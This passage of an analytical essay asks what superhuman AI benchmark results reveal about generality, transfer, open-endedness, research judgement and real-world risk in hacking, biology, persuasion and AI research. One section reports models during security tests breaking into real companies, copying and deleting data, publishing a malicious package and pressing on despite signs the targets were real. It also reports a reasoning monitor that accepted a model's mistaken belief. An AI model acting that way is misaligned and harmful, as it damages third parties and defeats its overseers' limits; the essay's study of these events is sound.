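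Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At its maximum effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could finish the games, so the result is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar things quickly.

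But Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. Counting actions also measures only the experience a system gains during the test, while Chollet's formula divides by what it learned beforehand as well. A language model has learned an enormous amount before the test, and that amount is very hard to calculate.

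*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Morris and colleagues, whose grid classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, rate systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, regardless of how they acquired their skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper levels of the grid. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone.

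The grid has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. More levels would be useful for warnings, because people could notice a system go from mastering one field to mastering five, long before it can do nearly everything.

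"Most tasks" is vague too. A system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and incompetent at the rest could arguably count as a Virtuoso, even if the other 40% included everything it would need to run a laboratory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the grid, acknowledges that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities that a general system should match.

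In 2023 Richard Ngo, who had asked for examples of warning signs three years earlier, suggested calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at things they can do in a minute, such as answering a question about a short text, and a one-month AGI would beat them at month-long projects. This puts generality on a scale with familiar units.

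But the same system can be at very different points on the scale in different fields. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were fairly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. One reason was that models were poor at perceiving images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. A single value of t would hide these gaps, so Ngo's measure, like the grid, needs a published list of tasks.

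### Does training in one field improve others?

A language model that gets better at mathematics may not get better at anything else. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that had improved at mathematical reasoning, comparing their results in mathematics with their results in science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models did not carry their gains in mathematics over to other fields.

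The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating written solutions, and others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning tended to improve the model in other fields too, while imitation often made it worse at them. A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability in other fields unless people know how the developer trained it.

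Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 92,000 problems from six fields. The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it trained on other fields. It improved at logic puzzles, simulating what a program will do, and reading tables mainly when it practised those tasks directly. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's earlier training on internet text, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and science but far less of the other three. The model therefore already knew a lot about the first three fields, and practice in one field could bring out its knowledge of another.

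If that explanation is right, transfer should be strong between subjects that people write about a lot and weak for skills that people rarely write about. A superhuman result in mathematics would then be decent evidence of skill in physics but poor evidence of skill at repairing a pump.

Code seems to help at an earlier stage as well. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, their best mixture improved reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2%. These gains are modest, so a 50% improvement in programming wouldn't suggest a similar improvement in law.

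All these models were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Larger models may transfer more, but only their developers can easily run the controlled comparison.

### Do scores that rise together show general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and outsiders can check this more easily. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests and found that a single number for each model accounted for about 80% of the variation.

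The research institute Epoch AI uses the same regularity to combine dozens of benchmarks into one index. Its model assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's overall capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. Each model has the same C on every benchmark, so the formula would fit badly if skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at programming.

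In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns that the single number leaves out. Besides general capability, he found a second pattern he called "Claudiness", because it set Anthropic's Claude models apart. They were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Two models can therefore have the same overall capability but different strengths and weaknesses, which depend partly on what their developers choose to work on.

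People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers treat results on sets of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence, mostly without consulting research on human testing.

The comparison with people can mislead, because scores can be correlated without any transfer between skills. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models usually have more computing power and more training data of every kind, so their scores in mathematics and law may rise together even if neither skill helps the other.

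The correlation is still useful for predicting what a new model can do. If every previous model with a given mathematics score was also good at programming, the next model with that score probably will be too. But this prediction depends on developers continuing to train models in the usual way. It fails for systems built to excel at one thing, which are the most likely to set a superhuman record in a single field.

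### When is a system open-ended?

Generality concerns tasks that already exist. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the series of results it produces, such as games, designs or proofs, stays both novel and learnable. The results are novel if an observer who stops studying them finds later ones harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier results makes the later ones easier to predict.

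These invented figures show how often a Go expert correctly guesses the moves of a program that is still training.

| Games the expert has studied | Month 2 games | Month 3 games | Month 4 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Months 1 and 2 | – | 42% | 33% |
| Months 1 to 3 | – | – | 40% |

The figures fall along each row, so the games count as novel, and rise down each column, so the games count as learnable. Random moves would fail the test because no amount of study would make them easier to predict. A program that had stopped improving would also fail, because its later games would be no harder to predict than its earlier ones.

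By this definition, AlphaZero could be open-ended for a strong player during much of its training. Hughes and colleagues point out that an average player would be surprised sooner and eventually could no longer learn anything from its style. The rules of Go fix every legal move and how each game ends, so Go is not an open-ended domain. A system can therefore keep surprising and teaching people while remaining entirely narrow.

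Mathematics is an open-ended domain because mathematicians keep inventing new objects and asking new questions about them. When a theorem prover works through a list of conjectures, much of that open-endedness comes from the people who wrote the list. A proof checker can confirm that each proof is correct, but not that it is novel or learnable. A prover could produce trivial variations on known theorems, which mathematicians would soon find predictable, or a correct proof of ten million steps from which they learned nothing.

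Choosing research questions is a harder test. An open-ended research system would have to keep finding questions whose answers surprise specialists but also help them understand its later work. Evaluators could test this much as in the Go example, by asking specialists to predict the system's next findings, letting them study its earlier ones, and seeing whether their predictions improve. The test would be slow because some findings take years to confirm.

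The definition is awkward to use for warnings because a system that advanced beyond what any human could follow would no longer be learnable. It would then stop counting as open-ended for human observers just when it had become most capable. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system might act as its own observer, with each result surprising it and helping it predict the next. If experts can no longer learn from a system's results, evaluators would have to find out whether the results had become random or just too advanced.

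### Why checkable tasks advance fastest

AI has made its most impressive progress on tasks whose results are easy to mark reliably as right or wrong. The checker matters because it provides the training signal. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model might write 16 solutions to each problem. If a checker passes four of them, training makes the choices that led to those four more likely and the choices behind the other 12 less likely. A computer can repeat this with millions of problems without a person reading any of the solutions.

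An unreliable marker provides much less information. Suppose a model writes 100 research proposals, of which 20 are good. A perfect marker would pass only those 20. A marker that is right 60% of the time would pass 12 of the good proposals and 32 of the bad ones, so only 27% of the proposals it rewarded would be good. Training would still push the model in the right direction, but only weakly. Real markers also make consistent mistakes, so if one favours confident writing, the model will learn to write confidently.

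Delayed feedback is also a problem. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A laboratory that must wait two years to learn whether a direction was fruitful can't repeat the exercise a million times.

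Work at Anthropic suggests that having a score to improve helps AI agents a lot. In August 2026, agents there outdid 28 experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour in small models, and they had a measurable score for each failure. Anthropic found that starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

The same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge which AI safety proposals were worth pursuing. If models could do this as well as experts, they could also grade work that is currently expensive to grade.

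Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, rated the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had rated one at least two points higher than the other. That left 92 pairs, for which they estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

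The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5 was only just better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

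Part of the failure came from models giving too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and did much worse on the pairs that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. A developer may be able to correct this bias without making the model any better at research.

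TASTE is also a small test based on quick judgements. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were valuable, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally be right. With only 92 pairs, a real improvement from 50% to 58% could easily go unnoticed, so Wang's results don't prove that newer models have made no progress.

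### Are hard-to-check tasks improving too?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. In his view, checkability is a matter of degree, the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over.

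Some of his evidence is strong. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Models have also improved steadily on a test of judging more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match experts in the first half of 2028. His evidence about books is weaker. He reports that AI-generated books now earn about 10% of book revenue, but sales don't show that a model can sustain quality over a long novel.

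Todd also cites a test that seems to contradict TASTE. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for every model so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Sherburn measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

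By this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn found no acceleration when measuring only the quality of the final results. The models seem to have improved much faster at using fewer experiments than at reaching better answers.

TasteVal and TASTE test different abilities, though both use the word "taste". In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and every experiment produces a score, so the model soon finds out whether its idea worked. In TASTE, the model has to judge whether a project is worth starting.

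The same split appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they usually preferred the designs from almost all the models released in 2026. Yet the graders thought the models' questions were less valuable than Snyder's.

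The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a research question may depend partly on people valuing what other people choose to ask. If so, no model could be superhuman at choosing questions in political science, because there would be no common standard for it to exceed. This seems less likely in AI safety, where a neglected problem can cause harm whether or not anyone finds it interesting.

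*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to the opposite result. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on their concrete approaches. However, this test rewards models for predicting what people will do, so it would count a brilliant method that nobody had tried as a failure.

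METR's November tests also gave mixed results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But according to Newsroom America, models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

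Todd is probably right that AI is still improving at hard-to-check tasks, but more slowly than at easy-to-check ones. The tests so far suggest that AI learns the easier-to-check parts first, starting with carrying out a study, then designing one, and only later deciding which study is worth doing. The evidence for the last step is thin, partly because experts agree so little about which studies are worth doing.

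### What should come with a superhuman score?

A superhuman score alone shows only that somebody has found a way to do one task extremely well. Before treating it as a sign of general ability, evaluators should test whether the same system also does well in very different fields without further training. Somebody other than the developer should choose the test tasks after training has finished. Several of the tasks should have no automatic grader, because a system that excels only where one exists may have learned each skill by practising against it.

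If the chip designer also wrote good legal advice and planned sound biology experiments, and blinded specialists confirmed this, that would be substantial evidence of breadth. It would also be evidence of transfer if an earlier version was poor at both and the developer's records show that the only new training was in chip design. The developer should also disclose how much practice the system needed. Learning chip design from a few hundred examples would be much more worrying than learning it from a billion simulated chips, because the system could then learn other things from a few hundred examples too.

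Open-endedness would need separate evidence from general ability, because the AI chip designer might be open-ended for years while remaining limited to chip design. To be open-ended, it would have to go beyond the specifications people gave it, find problems that engineers hadn't thought to pose, and keep producing solutions that engineers could learn from.

Outsiders can run many of these checks, but they usually can't see a system's training data or retrain a copy with the mathematics left out. If a developer announces a superhuman result and declines to say how it trained the system, outsiders should still test the system in other domains, but they should treat any claim about transfer, reassuring or alarming, as a guess.

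## Which superhuman skills can do harm in the real world?

Generality and open-endedness alone don't determine whether a system can do harm. A narrow system can be dangerous if the one thing it does well is breaking into computers. To judge a superhuman result, people therefore also need to know the skill's real-world reach, which is how much skill in that domain can change things outside the test, with or without human help.

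### Bostrom's list and four questions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six skills that would give an AI strategic power if it were far better at them than people are.

| Skill | What an AI could get from it |
|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Better versions of itself |
| Strategy | Plans that reach distant goals despite intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers and influence over organisations |
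| Hacking | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and other new tools |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence and services |

Chess isn't on Bostrom's list, although it involves planning against an intelligent opponent. A chess plan works only on a chessboard, winning brings at most some prize money, and anyone can decline to play. Each skill on the list produces something an AI could use for other purposes. Bostrom singled out the first skill, improving AI, because an AI good enough at it could use it to acquire the other five.

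Bostrom was mainly thinking about an AI that pursues its own aims, so his list fits loss of control better than misuse. A terrorist already has aims and a plan, and may need help with only one step. Four questions apply to both risks.

1. *Can the output act on the world directly?* An attack program does its damage as soon as someone runs it. AlphaFold's protein shapes do nothing until a scientist uses them.
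2. *How much human help or equipment does it need?* Some skills need only an internet connection. Others need a laboratory, trained hands or a building full of computer chips.
3. *How quickly can defenders respond?* A bank can cancel a stolen card in minutes, but a new vaccine takes months at best.
4. *Does the skill produce further AI progress?* If it does, other dangerous skills will arrive sooner.

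Chess is harmless on all four questions, while hacking, biology and AI research are each worrying on at least one, though not on the same ones.

### Hacking needs almost nothing except a computer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because it was so good at hacking. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

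The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to take over. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

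A model that finds flaws is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to large technology companies and to people who maintain open-source software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. This works only if the head start is longer than the repairs take. A maintainer may write a fix in a day, but every hospital and factory that uses the software then has to install it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw at any that hasn't.

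By the autumn, criminals were using AI agents for cyberattacks on a large scale. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to a CyberScoop article of November 2026. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought illicitly resold access to models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

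None of that required superhuman skill. An attack that any competent criminal could carry out becomes more dangerous when one criminal can try it on ten thousand companies in a night. For misuse, the price of mediocre hacking may be a better warning sign than the highest score any model has achieved.

The rise began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so defenders who took the announcement as a warning had only months to prepare. This gap isn't a proper measurement of lead time, because there is no evidence that the attackers' models were as capable as Mythos Preview.

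### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three similar incidents, and a later search found a fourth. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

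In each of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model was doing an exercise in which it had to get secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment gave it access. One model mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

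These incidents were warning shots because the models harmed real systems, and the incidents are also evidence of what the models can do. According to Anthropic, a single copy of the model actively worked for between about 10 and 34 hours in each run, with nobody guiding it. Tests on the simulated company network couldn't have shown that a model would keep going that long against real targets.

The incidents are weaker evidence of exceptional skill. btw.media reports that Anthropic said the first three intrusions relied on basic weaknesses, not previously unknown flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into an application. A person who tried that many targets would also find a weak one, but people rarely have the patience, while a model can keep trying at little cost.

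Anthropic changed its mind about what the incidents show about the models' behaviour. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents, altering the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

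In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless. The other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified where it was, but carried on in most re-runs.

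Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden what they did or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that an AI would scheme to escape, but better evidence of a more ordinary danger, that a capable system can do harm because it is very persistent in trying to finish a task.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think even this gives the models too much credit. They argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that the hacking incidents were really about poor security, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts blame from companies to their products.

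They are right about the immediate cause. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But poor security doesn't explain why Mythos 5 ignored the signs that it had got out. It also doesn't explain a separate incident that the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, the testers in that incident had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

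Greater ability doesn't necessarily make this behaviour worse. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models harmed the recreated systems only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% predicts their behaviour on a real network.

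Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably blocked this behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. When defenders use one AI to monitor another, the monitor can repeat the other's mistake.

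### Would extreme hacking skill threaten everyone's survival?

Some people expect AI to become better at hacking than any human team could ever be, but think this would cause a disaster but not human extinction. An attacker who shut down power grids, hospitals and payment systems in many countries could kill a great many people. But survivors would disconnect machines, repair what they could and turn very strongly against AI. Killing everyone would require an AI to sustain a long plan against people who knew about it and fought back. That takes strategy, which Bostrom lists as a separate skill, and success at strategy is much harder to check automatically than success at breaking into a computer. If AI learns hard-to-check skills more slowly, the disaster should come before AI can carry out such a plan, giving people time to react.

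Two replies are worth taking seriously. One is that the damage a hacker can do depends on what software controls. If armies automate their weapons and factories run on robots, the same AI will be able to do much more damage by hacking. The other is that the missing strategic skill may not need to be very original. Individuals have taken over countries with old methods, most of which are described in the text that language models are trained on.

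Hacking can also help an AI gain other skills on the list, since an AI that can break into computers can steal money, computing power or the weights of a stronger model. Even so, the view seems right about hacking alone. A hacking milestone is strong evidence that companies and governments should improve their defences quickly, but much weaker evidence that extinction is close. However, someone who would act only to prevent extinction would be ignoring a lot of deaths.

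### Biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work

Biology poses nearly the opposite problem from hacking. A model's advice about viruses does nothing until someone with materials, equipment and manual skill acts on it. But defenders may take weeks to notice an outbreak and months to make a vaccine, whereas a company can restore a hacked system from its backups.

In 2025, AI outscored human experts on a test of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems with viruses, described by Götting and colleagues in *Virology Capabilities Test*. Expert virologists answered about 22% correctly, even with internet access and questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. By the definition used here, that is superhuman performance on a skill that sounds dangerous.

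*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people who have never worked in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that could use only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

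This is the best evidence so far that a superhuman exam score can overstate a model's real-world effect. The novices could get good answers, but they still had to ask the right questions, notice when something had gone wrong and keep their cells alive.

The result offers limited reassurance, partly because so few people finished. With about 76 people in each group, 5% and 7% amount to four and five people. A trial of that size would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

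The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the best public models of late 2026 are several generations ahead. It did not cover people with some training, who can already handle a pipette and might need only the expert advice. The null result is therefore a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 turned beginners into weapon-makers, but not a good reason to doubt that current models do. Somebody would have to repeat the trial every year or so to keep the result up to date, which is expensive because it takes a real laboratory and months of people's time.

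### Persuasion

Persuasion needs only a conversation, so it could let an AI or a criminal get around obstacles in other domains by asking someone for help. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports an experiment that measured how far people's opinions moved when nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models.

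Making models larger, or telling them about the person they were talking to, made little difference to how persuasive they were. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

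Those are meaningful effects, but shifting someone's opinion on a tax policy is far easier than getting them to hand over a password or join a plot. The participants had also agreed to talk, whereas real targets can walk away. Persuasion belongs on the list of skills to watch, though no experiment has yet found anything like the irresistible manipulator Bostrom imagined.

### AI research is the skill that produces other skills

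An AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous because it brings forward every other dangerous ability, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. On every question except the fourth, it looks almost as harmless as mathematics. Its output is code, experiments and better models, which don't directly hurt anyone, and it needs an enormous number of chips, which only a few companies have.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which make up a large part of AI research.

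In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data behind METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time, which METR puts at about 3.6 months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With such an error, METR's top figure of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the time horizons, which is a problem for defining a milestone as a particular time horizon.

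Models are weaker at deciding what to measure. METR's staff found that none of the tests the models designed were useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Anthropic's August study of AI agents as alignment researchers fits this pattern because people chose the problems and supplied the scores. The study also illustrates that this skill can make AI safer as well as more capable.

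### How the slow part limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two stay the same, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes only about 3.6 times faster.

In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

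Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who used the same reasoning about computers with many processors.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 16.8 times |

If AI does 80% of the work on a project, the project can go at most five times faster, even if AI's share takes no time at all. If AI does its share ten times faster than people would, the project goes 3.6 times faster. Making AI another ten times faster raises that speed-up to 4.8, while extending it to 95% of the work at the original speed raises it to 6.9. Which parts of research still need a person therefore matters more as a warning sign than how superhuman a model is at coding.

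The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, but in practice they change it. When coding takes almost no effort, researchers may try things that used to take too much work, and progress may speed up more than the formula predicts. They may also fill the time with experiments of little value, in which case progress speeds up less. Measuring whether the resulting models are improving faster is more reliable.

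### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR tried to find out by looking inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about unreleased models, records of computing use and interviews with staff. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 times to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

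This surprised several experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Outsiders were less likely to notice because the trend looked less steep without the unreleased models.

Readers can't check this finding, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A careful organisation saw the data and was persuaded, which is some evidence for the finding, but this is one organisation's judgement about one company.

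In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already reached the level of acceleration that its safety policy describes as dramatic. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year.

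It is hard to tell whether AI's contributions to AI research will compound. Suppose each round of improvements doubles the productivity of research labour, and the first round takes 12 months. If later rounds are no harder to find, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and an unlimited number of rounds would fit into two years. If each round is twice as hard to find as the last, every round takes 12 months and progress stays steady. If each is three times as hard, progress slows down, even though AI does more and more of the research.

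Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this into three steps. Better AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more research, and more research has to produce better AI. He thinks METR's finding is strong evidence for the first step, because a moderate improvement in the models was worth a lot of labour, but only slight evidence for the other two. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but he thinks whether a runaway acceleration follows "could go either way".

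### The sceptics' case

The most common objection is that computing power limits progress. AI researchers learn what works by training models, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips to train on. In the strictest version of this argument, progress depends only on the scarcest input, so doubling the labour without adding computing power achieves nothing.

Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strict version, because growth in labour sped up while growth in computing power did not. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which the shortage of computing power starts to limit progress later. Some training methods may also show their benefits only in very large models, so small experiments would not find them, however many were run. But Sherburn's TasteVal results suggest that models may need fewer experiments than people do.

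A second objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real research job. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on tasks that its own researchers gave to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In METR's tests, the best public models complete half of tasks that take up to 27 hours, so on this evidence the time horizon for OpenAI's everyday research is about a tenth as long.

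Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the gap between benchmark estimates and performance inside AI companies look larger by requiring 80% success instead of 50%. By his figures, models reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while extending the benchmark trend to September 2026 gives 26.7 hours. When he compares the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are still 33 and 41 times too long.

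Some of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation, because METR's own November figure was 27 hours at 50% success, and the figure for 80% is always shorter. Critics have also told Naam that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is ahead, since it hasn't published comparable data. But Naam is right on his main point, that companies' real work is messier than any benchmark and agents often fail at it.

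An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. If the researcher spends half an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result, and has to do the whole task in the 54% of cases where the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The researcher therefore works about 1.4 times faster, so Naam's data and METR's finding are compatible. Researchers are using agents heavily, and some of the top ones at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day.

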